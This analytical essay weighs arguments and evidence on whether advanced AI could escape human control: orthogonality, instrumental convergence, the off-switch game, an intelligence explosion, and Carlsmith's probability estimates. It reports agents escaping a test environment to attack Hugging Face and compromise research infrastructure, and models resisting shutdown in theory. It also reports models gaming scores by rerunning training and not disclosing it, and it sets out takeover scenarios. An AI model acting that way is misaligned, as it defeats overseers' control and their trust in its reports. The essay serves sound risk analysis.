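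Wiener explains why turning a machine off may not work. People can intervene only if they know something is going wrong, and a fast machine may finish before they find out. He compares these people to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand because the body sends no signals about its position. Even in 1960, a checkers program could learn to beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. Wiener concludes that when we can't interrupt a machine in time, we should be "quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" is the one we really want.

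Stuart Russell extended the point to the whole field in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In what he calls the standard model of AI, engineers build a machine that optimizes, give it an objective and let it run. He names the danger after King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. In one of Russell's examples, someone asks a superintelligent system to cure cancer as fast as possible. Within weeks it has given tumors to every living person, because that is the quickest way to test possible cures.

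If the system in this story doesn't realize that people would object, it is too ignorant to be superintelligent. Thorstad put the scenario to GPT-4o, which was already an old language model, and it refused at once and gave sensible moral reasons. The story is more worrying if the system knows that people would object and carries on anyway. Whether a very intelligent machine could be like that depends on how intelligence relates to goals.

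### Can any level of intelligence go with any goal?

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, one that an agent pursues for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A system could be highly skilled in this sense and only use that skill to make paperclips or count the grains of sand on a beach.

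He allows for some exceptions. A very simple system couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and a system that urgently wanted to become unintelligent wouldn't stay intelligent for long. He also distinguishes intelligence from being reasonable in a fuller sense. Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. We might call this man irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner.

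The orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible. The forum post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people go from this to the much stronger claim that hostile goals are likely, and so overstate the danger. Bostrom did add that a machine whose only goal was to calculate pi would probably be easier to build than one with humane values. That seemed reasonable in 2012, but it is less obvious today because engineers begin by training models on an enormous amount of human writing, which is full of human concerns.

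Müller and Cannon (2021) raise a more fundamental objection in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, arguing that the case for existential risk uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. A Go program is superhuman at Go, but it is no threat because it considers nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would need to take a wider view and think, for example, "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off." But if it can think that, they ask, why can't it also think that some things are more important than winning at Go? They conclude that no single kind of intelligence makes the argument work, because a narrow planner can't escape our control and a broad thinker should be able to question its goals, though they add that they could be wrong.

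The two thoughts about Go are different, however. A program can't win while switched off, and any system that predicts the world well will learn this fact. But to judge that something matters more than winning, the system needs a standard of importance, and it starts with only its own. It could understand human ethics perfectly and still choose every action by its effect on the game. Müller and Cannon consider this possibility, which they call moral insight without moral motivation, and think it needs a good deal more defense.

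They are right that people often reconsider their goals, but usually by appealing to something else they care about. In one of their examples, an adult lets a child win at chess because the child's enjoyment matters more than the game. A machine that also cared about the child might do the same, but one that cared only about chess would have no reason to, however long it reflected. So greater intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, and a system's goals depend on how people build it.

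### How training produces goals nobody wrote down

Pachocki describes AI as "grown more than designed". Engineers no longer write an AI system's objectives line by line. Instead, a computer repeats a simple adjustment an enormous number of times, each time making the system slightly more likely to produce outputs that score well. Researchers can then find small mechanisms inside the system, much as neuroscientists do in a brain, but they cannot fully explain how the whole system behaves. They call a system misaligned if its goals differ from what its makers or users intend.

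Misalignment can arise when a system's reward doesn't match what its designers want. In an experiment that Thorstad recounts, researchers rewarded an agent for keeping the number of dry-looking tomato plants low. The agent learned to put a bucket over its head so that it saw no dry tomatoes, and it stopped watering. In another, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it according to the height of the red block. The robot learned to tip the red block on end instead of stacking it.

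Misalignment can also arise when the training score correctly measures the intended goal. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. During training, collecting keys always helped it open chests, so an agent that pursued keys for their own sake scored as well as one that collected them only to open chests. When the researchers put the agent somewhere with plenty of keys, it gathered keys and ignored the chests. This failure is called goal misgeneralization. More training of the same kind wouldn't have revealed it, because the two goals lead to different behavior only in situations that training left out.

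Thorstad thinks such examples are weak evidence about superintelligence. They mostly come from very simple systems, and he expects broader training to make large errors rarer, as it does in people. Any current language model can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. He also points out that a little misalignment is harmless, as in a system that values green tea slightly too highly. To endanger humanity, a system would have to care far too little about people losing control of their future, or care so much about something else that it would accept this loss.

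*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) responds to the argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who cofounded MIRI, that human values are fragile. He argued that if we left out just one, such as our dislike of boredom, the ideal future might be the same pleasant moment repeated forever. Grace replies that a face without a nose looks terrible too, but programs that learn to generate faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might leave it out, and a philosopher writing down human values from memory might leave out a value, but a system that learns from millions of examples makes smaller mistakes. People's values also differ, so an AI system's values could be some distance from any one person's and still be no further away than a stranger's.

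These objections work well against the older scenario, in which a programmer forgets to mention something important, and less well against a system that has learned what people value but doesn't always act on it. GPT-4o's refusal to spread tumors shows that it could give the right answer in a conversation. A model that spends days on a hard task, and is rewarded for finishing it, might act differently. Face generators are also an easy case, because people use them to make the same kind of images they were trained on. A superintelligent system would have to make decisions that no human example covers.

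This is why Pachocki calls generalization the fundamental challenge of alignment. As models become more capable, their training covers more situations, but people also use them for stranger and more abstract work. He distinguishes goal alignment, where a system tries to do the task it has been given, from value alignment, where it keeps to good principles even when its instructions conflict or the situation is new. Companies have a strong commercial reason to work on goal alignment, but value alignment matters more for control because a superintelligent system would often be in situations its makers hadn't foreseen.

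Pachocki describes two main ways of training for alignment. In one, developers write down how the model should behave, and usually another AI system rewards it for complying. This works very well on average, but it depends on which situations the training covers. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, they followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that went against the spirit of their training. The other method builds on the good behavior that a model has already absorbed from human writing, for example by training it on documents that encourage such behavior. If developers then train the model hard to achieve very difficult objectives, it may learn to distort its well-meaning thoughts to justify whatever achieves them. Pachocki thinks this probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model.

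Pachocki also reports progress, calling GPT-6 Astra "significantly better aligned" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But he writes that nobody has a satisfactory theory of generalization, or is likely to have one soon without the help of more powerful AI, so developers have to rely on testing. He concludes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. A commercial motive for that conclusion is harder to see than one for making his company's technology sound powerful.

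The evidence supports the claim that alignment training usually works but sometimes fails in new situations, and nobody can predict which ones. MIRI goes further than this and considers it very likely that a superintelligent system would pursue the wrong goals. How bad such a failure would be depends on what a system with somewhat wrong goals would do.

### Whether it would pursue goals at all

Some systems reliably achieve things without pursuing goals in the way the argument requires. Grace imagines a household robot that follows a huge number of rules, such as moving north when it is in the hallway. It might tidy the house very well, but it wouldn't look for new ways to do so or resist being stopped. The opposite extreme is a thermostat that buys mining companies to keep a room at 68 degrees. People fall somewhere between the two, and Grace sees no reason why the most useful machines must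 be at the dangerous end. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unexpected ways.

A system's reasons for seeking power also depend on how far ahead it plans. If it cares only about finishing its current task, most of those reasons disappear. Similarly, someone who only wants to win a timed chess game shouldn't spend that time raising money for better chess lessons.

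Both points are stronger for the AI of 2022 than for the AI of 2026. Grace describes how the world might look if strongly goal-directed systems stayed rare and demand was mainly for systems that turn an input into an output, as early chatbots and image generators did. Developers have since worked hard on agents that can carry out long projects and find their own way around obstacles, because customers will pay for them. A month-long programming task still doesn't require a model to care what happens in the following century, but the market has moved toward the more goal-directed systems that worry people.

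### Why different goals might lead to the same means

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves and gather resources unless someone deliberately prevented it. Bostrom developed this idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. Because certain things help with almost any goal, he expects agents with very different goals to pursue them. He names five:

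- **Survival**, since an agent that still exists can go on working toward its goal.
- **Keeping its present goals**, since an agent whose goals change will stop working toward the old ones.
- **Greater intelligence**, which leads to better decisions.
- **Better technology**, which gets more out of the same materials.
- **Resources**, such as energy, matter and computing power.

A system could resist being shut down without having a survival instinct, because being off would prevent it from achieving its goal. Russell's slogan for this is "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Even a modest goal could keep a system acting indefinitely. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to recount them again and again. Each check would be worth less than the one before, but if the agent wanted nothing else, it would have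 no reason to stop.

Bostrom lists exceptions here too. An agent might change its own goals to win the trust of others, or do without extra intelligence because it has good advisers. Competition from other powerful agents could leave it with more to lose than gain by expanding. But he warns against taking good behavior as proof of good goals. A system whose only goal was to calculate pi might cooperate only as long as doing so helped it produce more digits.

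Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. It would be useful to be a billionaire, but most people sensibly don't try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. Similarly, if an AI system's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, inventing new technology first would delay the milk. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that the instrumental convergence thesis needs an account of what it means to promote a goal.

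### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Several researchers have tried to replace these informal arguments with mathematics. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved the best-known result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They study an agent that moves between states of a simplified world, with a reward function that sets how much each state is worth to it. They proved that in worlds with certain symmetries, including many where someone can shut the agent down, the agent does best under most reward functions by keeping its options open.

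Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one final state, or stay on and then choose among three others. The four final states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, in some order. In 6 of the 24 possible orders, shutdown has the highest reward, so the agent does best by accepting it. In the other 18, or three-quarters, the agent does best by staying on. If staying on led to 99 final states instead of three, the share would be 99 percent. Shutdown is unlikely to be the best outcome because it is only one of many, so the agent can have a reason to avoid it even if it doesn't dislike being off.

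"Most" has a precise meaning here. Turner and colleagues proved that if the rewards in any reward function are shuffled among the states in every permitted way, at least half of the resulting versions favor keeping options open. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raises this to at least three-quarters in one example. It also suggests that in the video game *Pac-Man*, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best to die immediately.

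The theorem counts reward functions, but developers don't pick one at random. They train a system toward particular behavior, which may well include accepting shutdown. In the example above, they could give the shutdown state the reward of 4. The theorem also describes agents that choose perfectly, while training produces imperfect ones. Keeping options open is also much milder than taking over, since an agent that stays on so it can choose among three final states hasn't harmed anyone.

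Gallow grants the assumption most favorable to the argument, that an AI system's desires are a random draw from all possible desires, and works out which choices would then be more likely than chance. He finds that such an agent would lean toward choices that leave less to luck, toward keeping its present desires, and toward choices that give it more choices later. He finds no general tendency toward survival, greater intelligence, better technology or more resources. The tendencies he does find could be slight, since an agent with five options that picked one of them 21 percent of the time would be picking it more often than chance. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the tendency to keep present desires, arguing that an agent can be perfectly rational about means and ends without preserving its goals.

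Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would therefore seek some power, and that many agents would seek so much that humanity permanently lost control. Most people would like more money, but few would rob a bank for it, even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. Hardly anyone wants to rule the world. Thorstad argues that neither the theorem nor the informal arguments establish the third claim, the one a catastrophe requires.

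I think he is right about the theorem, but his comparison with people gives only limited comfort.

People hold back from robbing banks partly because they care about others, and it is uncertain whether an AI system would care in the same way. The other restraint is the effort and resources required. Grace notes that taking over the universe would help a little with finding romance, but would be so difficult and take so many resources that nobody considers it. Grace treats it as an open empirical question whether a superintelligent system would find a takeover easy enough to be obviously worthwhile. The third and fourth of Carlsmith's claims are therefore closely linked. The worse a system's goals, the less power it would need for a takeover to look attractive, and a system with nearly the right goals might never consider one.

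### The off-switch game

Engineers might be able to design a machine that has a reason not to resist shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed how this could work. The machine in the paper tries to do what is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once without asking the human, switch itself off, or defer, which means proposing the action and letting the human either allow it or press the off switch.

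Suppose the machine estimates that an action has a 60 percent chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40 percent chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.

Switching off is worth 0. If the machine defers to a human who knows which case holds, the human allows the action when it is good and presses the switch when it is bad. Deferring is therefore worth

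0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6.

The machine does best by leaving the off switch alone, because the human's decision gives it information it lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the human always chooses correctly, deferring to the human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad.

But people make mistakes. Suppose the machine is certain that the action is worth +10, and the human wrongly presses the switch 5 percent of the time. Deferring is worth 0.95 × 10 = +9.5, while acting at once is worth +10, so the machine no longer has a reason to defer. The table shows how this changes with the machine's confidence, assuming the human is equally likely to err whether the action is good or bad.

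| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a human who never errs | Deferring stops being best if the human errs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | +6 | 43% of the time |
| 90% | +7 | +9 | 18% of the time |
| 99% | +9.7 | +9.9 | 2% of the time |
| 100% | +10 | +10 | 0% of the time |

With a very unreliable human, the machine would switch itself off in the first row and go ahead without permission in the others. Sometimes we would want it to go ahead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. The danger is that a machine that is confident but wrong makes the same calculation as one that is right.

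A machine that keeps learning about people's wishes will tend to grow more confident about them, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) finds that too much certainty weakens its reason to defer to humans. Engineers could try to keep the machine uncertain, but the paper describes a fine balance, because too much uncertainty makes the machine useless. This loss of usefulness grows when the machine has more actions to choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms in a more realistic model that, when the human is fallible, a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

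The game also leaves out some ways things could go wrong. In the game, the human is the machine's only source of information about what is good. With another source, the machine might do better to disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself. Wiener's worry about speed also applies, because the +6 depends on the human understanding the proposal in time. Above all, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the machine is trying to do what is best for the human, and nobody yet knows how to ensure that through training.

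### Limiting what a system can do and shaping what it wants

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom divides the possible solutions into two groups. Capability control limits what a system can do, for example by keeping it off the internet or shutting it down automatically if it crosses a set limit. Motivation selection shapes its goals so that it wouldn't do harm even if it could. An off switch is a form of capability control, but as the game shows, it is reliable only if the machine has no incentive to disable it.

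Limiting what a system can do doesn't require understanding its goals, which makes this approach attractive while alignment is unreliable. But it depends on people building barriers that the system can't get through. Pachocki writes that models are becoming superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems. He also reports that OpenAI is less and less able to monitor its models by reading their written reasoning. Shaping a system's motives would hold up better as the system became more capable, but mistakes are harder to notice, because a system with the wrong goals might behave well whenever that served those goals. Developers therefore use both approaches, though keeping control of a system far more capable than its makers would depend mostly on its motives.

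### Whether people already control things smarter than themselves

Geoffrey Hinton has often said that there are hardly any examples of a more intelligent thing being controlled by a less intelligent one. *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?* (Bowkis, 2025) offers states and large companies as counterexamples. They know more and can do more than any individual, and some could do enormous damage, yet people have mostly kept them useful.

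Grace uses the comparison to object to the whole argument. Companies pursue goals, nobody can give them exactly the right ones, and they gain from power and resources. If those facts were enough to predict the end of humanity, companies should already have caused it. Intelligence also doesn't reliably bring individuals power. By one estimate Grace cites, people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne add that a state can seek power without destroying all its rivals, perhaps because it places at least some value on their people.

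So a less intelligent agent can sometimes control a more intelligent one. But states and companies are made of people. A government that orders a massacre needs soldiers who will carry it out, and a company that breaks the law has employees who may report it. States and companies also act slowly enough for others to respond, and they can't copy themselves quickly. An AI system might have none of these limits. Grace accepts that such differences could rescue the argument, but only if its defenders include them explicitly.

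Bowkis also observes that individuals usually restrain a state or a large company through another body of similar power, as when governments impose sanctions or the European Union regulates social media companies. Similarly, AI systems could check one another. In a method called debate, two equally capable models argue opposite sides before a human judge, in the hope that lies are easier to expose than to maintain. This could fail if the judge can't follow the argument, or if the models gain more by cooperating than by competing.

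### What current systems show

In existing systems, training can produce goals nobody intended, good behavior doesn't always carry over to new situations, and capable agents sometimes cross boundaries their developers thought they had taught them. This doesn't show that an AI system would hold a goal for years, decide that human control stood in its way, and set out to end that control permanently. That prediction is an extrapolation from the arguments about instrumental convergence, and Gallow's and Thorstad's criticisms apply fully to it.

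Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Some of the papers assumed that dangerous machines would be conscious or would come to fear their own deaths. The criticism of those papers is fair, but the argument that a superintelligent system might not stay under human control doesn't depend on either assumption, since a machine indifferent to its own existence may still have to stay on to finish its task. The reviewers searched for papers in September 2024, before most of the evidence from capable agents existed.

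That evidence has made it easier to believe that intended goals are hard to instill. It has done less to settle whether systems without those goals would seek power on a catastrophic scale, because a model that couldn't succeed has little reason to try. The absence of takeover attempts is therefore weak evidence about what a far more capable system would do. For the same reason, people who expect such attempts have difficulty proving their case in advance.

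## Whether a loss of control could become global and permanent

An AI system can escape its makers' control without causing a catastrophe, and people can regain control, as they did with some of OpenAI's agents in 2026. The attack on Hugging Face that year came from a swarm of OpenAI's agents that had broken out of a test environment. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that another swarm took over a page on a German wiki, and that OpenAI had failed to disclose the takeover. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in July, after discovering that agents had compromised the company's research infrastructure, staff shut down a service used for training and later restored it with tighter restrictions.

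### What would have to happen next

For a loss of control to become global and permanent, an AI system would first need an advantage over everyone who might oppose it, including governments and other AI systems. It would need that advantage in abilities that decide conflicts, such as hacking, planning, persuasion and designing new technology.

The system would also need computers and electricity, and at present people build and maintain the equipment that supplies both. It might steal computing time, earn money, or trick people into working for it. To do without people, it would need factories, power plants and robots that run themselves.

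The human response would then have to fail. People might notice too late, disagree about what was happening, or depend on the system they wanted to switch off. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) gives the example of Facebook, which would be difficult to turn off even if it turned out to be bad for society, because it is deeply embedded in people's lives and powerful interests have formed around it.

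Finally, recovery would have to fail. After most disasters the cause goes away, and survivors can rebuild. An AI system that was still running could keep survivors from rebuilding, so even a large number of them would not guarantee a recovery.

Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each of these steps needs its own evidence. An agent breaking out of a test environment is some evidence of how a disaster might start, but very little evidence of whether people could recover from it. The steps are also connected, because a system far enough ahead could use the same abilities to gain resources, defeat the response and block recovery. Whether a loss of control could become global and permanent therefore depends heavily on how large the system's advantage could become, and how quickly.

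### Good's intelligence explosion

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described how a machine's advantage might grow very fast. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Brookings quotes Good as saying that an intelligence explosion would then "unquestionably" follow. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

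Whether the explosion happens depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose AI does all the research, and the first doubling of its ability takes 12 months. The improved AI then works twice as fast, but the next doubling takes more work because the easy discoveries have already been made. The table shows how long the first three doublings would take. In the last column, each doubling of ability makes research only about 1.4 times as fast, because experiments need computer time and the number of computers stays the same.

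| Work needed for each new doubling | Months per doubling if research speed doubles | Months per doubling if computers hold research back |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the last | 12, 9, 6.8 | 12, 12.7, 13.5 |
| 2 times the last | 12, 12, 12 | 12, 17, 24 |
| 3 times the last | 12, 18, 27 | 12, 25, 54 |

Only the top left case is explosive. Each doubling there takes less time than the last, and all of them together would take less than 48 months, so progress would reach some physical limit within that time. With the same problems but a fixed supply of computers, progress slows slightly. The word "unquestionably" was therefore too strong, even for a machine that could do everything a human researcher does.

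MIRI points to AlphaGo Zero, a program that in three days went from knowing nothing about Go to being able to beat any human. But it could play millions of games against itself and learn immediately who had won. An AI researcher testing a new way to train large models may have to wait days for results and pay heavily for the computers.

### AI research by AI in 2026

There is now some evidence that AI agents are close to doing AI research as well as an ordinary human technician. In July 2025 Brookings wrote that there was "not a shred of evidence" for this. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of its human research staff.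 This figure measures running time, and an agent can run all day without discovering anything, so it does not show that the agents produced three days of research output, as Kahn reports.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached the High level for self-improvement in the company's safety ratings. GPT-6.2 Astra reached that level four months later.

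Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar change. By May 2026 the company's model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its codebase. Anthropic also regularly tests how much its models can speed up a small training program. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

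In these tasks, someone else sets the goal and decides how to score the results. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents designed their own tests of whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 percent of the performance gap the researchers were measuring, compared with 23 percent for two people in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing which goals to pursue.

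Outside researchers have found the same weakness. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an experiment by Epoch AI, a research group. Two models, each given 3,000 hours of specialized chip time, tried to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that they had never seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, apparently by adapting older methods, and Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and neither properly disclosed this in its write-up. Newer models that probably remembered the published method did better but still could not match it, which suggests that models are limited by their ability to carry out ideas as well as to come up with them.

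Other tests have had similar results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers and had the papers' authors grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a study of seven models on 36 long tasks, concludes that current agents work more like engineers improving a product than like independent researchers.

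Matching a good new paper within a week or so is a demanding test that many human researchers would fail too. Agents that fail it could still speed up research a great deal by doing the engineering while people choose the questions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, looked for this kind of speedup at Anthropic over 11 weeks in 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that METR tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

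The size of the effect is uncertain. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks. Including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

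Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much research labor must have sped up if the pace of AI progress has truly doubled. AI improves through both better software and more computing power, so if software alone caused the doubling, software must be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. If experiments matter as much as researchers' labor, that labor must have sped up by roughly the square of this number. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the speedup at 4 to 9 times, and perhaps 10 times now that the easier discoveries have gone. If the gains keep compounding, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

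Squaring also magnifies any error in METR's estimate. If the estimate were 1.1 instead of 2, the same steps would give a labor speedup of about 1.3 to 1.4 times, and if it were 2.9, they would give about 15 to 23 times. The forecast of superintelligence within a year also depends on the gains outpacing the growing difficulty of the work, as in the top left case of the table. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but we can't tell from one year of data which row of the table we are in.

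AI is already helping to build better AI, as Good expected, though people still choose the direction and check the results. This makes a sudden, large advantage more plausible than it was in 2025. But competing companies are automating their research too, so one system wouldn't necessarily get far ahead of all the others. Faster research also doesn't make today's models catastrophic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, even though they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

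### Carlsmith's six premises as a calculation

In his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith estimated the probability of each of his six claims, assuming the earlier ones were true. Multiplying these estimates gives the probability that all six are true.

| Claim about the years up to 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI agents become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
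| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Agents with the intended goals are much harder to build than flawed but attractive ones | 40% | 21% |
| Some flawed agents seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| The problem grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith thought people would probably contain the problem even after a trillion dollars of damage. On his numbers, the chance of very costly failures that stop short of an existential catastrophe is about 8 percent, higher than the chance of an existential catastrophe itself.

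Carlsmith's claim about powerful agents is the most out of date. He meant agents that understand what power would let them do and outperform the best people at some tasks that confer power, such as science or hacking. Pachocki's warning suggests that models are already reaching that level in hacking. Raising the claim's probability to 95 percent increases Carlsmith's overall estimate from 5.1 to 7.5 percent, and raising it to 100 percent increases the estimate only to 7.9 percent.

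The probability that the problem would grow until humanity lost power could plausibly vary more. The next table varies these two probabilities and holds the other four fixed.

| Chance that power-seeking grows into permanent loss of power | Powerful agents at 65% | Powerful agents at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| 40% | 5.1% | 7.5% |
| 80% | 10.3% | 15.0% |

Someone who is certain that powerful AI is coming can still reasonably put the existential risk below 2 percent if they expect people to contain its failures.

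Critics say that multiplying the probabilities of many steps understates the risk. Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy", and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, raised it in a review of Carlsmith's report. People are reluctant to put any step close to 100 percent, so a long enough list will make almost anything look unlikely. Ten steps at 90 percent each come to about 35 percent. People also forget to estimate each step as if the earlier ones had already happened. If good goals have turned out to be hard to instill, for example, we should expect more trouble at the later steps.

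Suppose there is an even chance that we live in a dangerous world or a safe one. In the dangerous world, bad goals, power-seeking and permanent loss of power each have an 80 percent chance, given the step before. In the safe world each has a 10 percent chance. The average for each step is 45 percent, and multiplying three of those gives 9 percent. But the correct answer is the average of the two worlds:

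0.5 × 0.8<sup>3</sup> + 0.5 × 0.1<sup>3</sup> = 26%.

Once we assume that the goals have turned out badly, we are probably in the dangerous world, so the chance of power-seeking should rise from 45 percent to 72 percent, and the chance of permanent loss of power after that should rise to 79 percent.

Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional, so multiplying them is valid if he made these adjustments well. Splitting an argument into steps also protects against the opposite mistake of finding a detailed story convincing because it is vivid, even though every added detail makes it less probable. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from 5 percent to more than 10 percent. The 5 percent figure still illustrates the method, but it is no longer his view.

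### Whether anything could kill everyone

Carlsmith's last two claims don't require anyone to die. RAND, an American policy institute, studied extinction separately in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to refute it by examining nuclear war, engineered pathogens and geoengineering (deliberate interference with the climate).

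Vermeer and his colleagues found extinction extremely hard to bring about by any of these means, because people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. They thought that even a war using every existing nuclear weapon would probably leave survivors. A pathogen might kill nearly everyone, but isolated groups would probably escape it, so extinction would also require hunting them down. Extreme heating could leave no safe place, but causing it would take a huge industrial effort that others might notice. They did not show that AI could cause extinction in any of these ways, but they could not rule it out, and they found pathogens and geoengineering harder to dismiss than nuclear war.

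They also described what an AI system would need to carry out such a plan. It would have to aim at extinction, control important physical systems, persuade or deceive people long enough to avoid being stopped, and keep running after its human maintainers were gone. Progress toward any of these would be a useful warning sign.

The study depends on scenarios that people can describe, so it offers little evidence about methods that only a superintelligent system would find. The requirement that the system aim at extinction is also debatable. People have unintentionally wiped out many species by taking their land, and a system that expanded its industry without caring about the climate could do the same to us.

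### Extinction by default, or a normal technology

That is roughly what Yudkowsky and Soares expect. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers can't choose the goals of the systems they train, and that a superintelligent system would use the planet's resources for purposes that don't include people. They don't claim to know how it would win. Someone playing a much stronger chess program can likewise predict that they will lose without knowing which moves it will make.

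But chess players start with equal forces. Even the best program loses to a good player if it starts with too few pieces, and an AI system that depended on people for its electricity might be in a similar position. The analogy is more convincing if people have already given the system control of laboratories, factories and weapons.

Yudkowsky and Soares have a better argument, which is that there may be no chance to learn from mistakes. Engineers usually make things safe by studying how early versions fail. But tests on a system too weak to take over can't show for certain how it would behave if it could, and the first system strong enough to succeed might leave nobody to correct the design. This makes the first attempt to build such a system unusually dangerous, though it doesn't show that the attempt must fail. Extinction is the default outcome only if every one of Carlsmith's claims is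 close to certain, and the evidence for the later ones is much too weak to establish that.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take nearly the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in charge. New methods have to become products, and organizations then have to rearrange their work around them. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, since a clever system can do only what its access allows. A company putting AI in charge of something important would first test it on smaller jobs, and could limit its access, audit its work and install automatic shutoffs.

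If they are right, people would have many chances to notice a problem before any system controlled enough to threaten everyone. Hospitals and power grids do adopt new technology slowly, but AI companies adopt it quickly. The median OpenAI researcher by agent use used agents only modestly at the start of 2026, but was using more than $600 worth a day by mid-August. Slow adoption also limits only the access that people choose to give, and agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone there having decided to adopt them.

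OpenAI's response that summer supports part of each view. The company found the problem and restricted its own work, as institutions are supposed to. But when it tightened security around the Astra model in August, the computing power used for experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in a week, and other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity. Restricting one model can therefore leave the overall pace of research much the same.

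### Danger without a rogue system

Nielsen thinks the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence gives to whoever or whatever uses it, and that the argument about rogue systems has distracted both sides from this. A system that understands nature deeply will learn how to cause diseases as well as cure them, just as quantum mechanics led to both modern electronics and nuclear weapons. He worries that there may be a "recipe for ruin", something cheap and easy to make that could kill more than 90 percent of humanity. Nobody knows of one today, but superintelligence could find in a few years what might otherwise have taken centuries.

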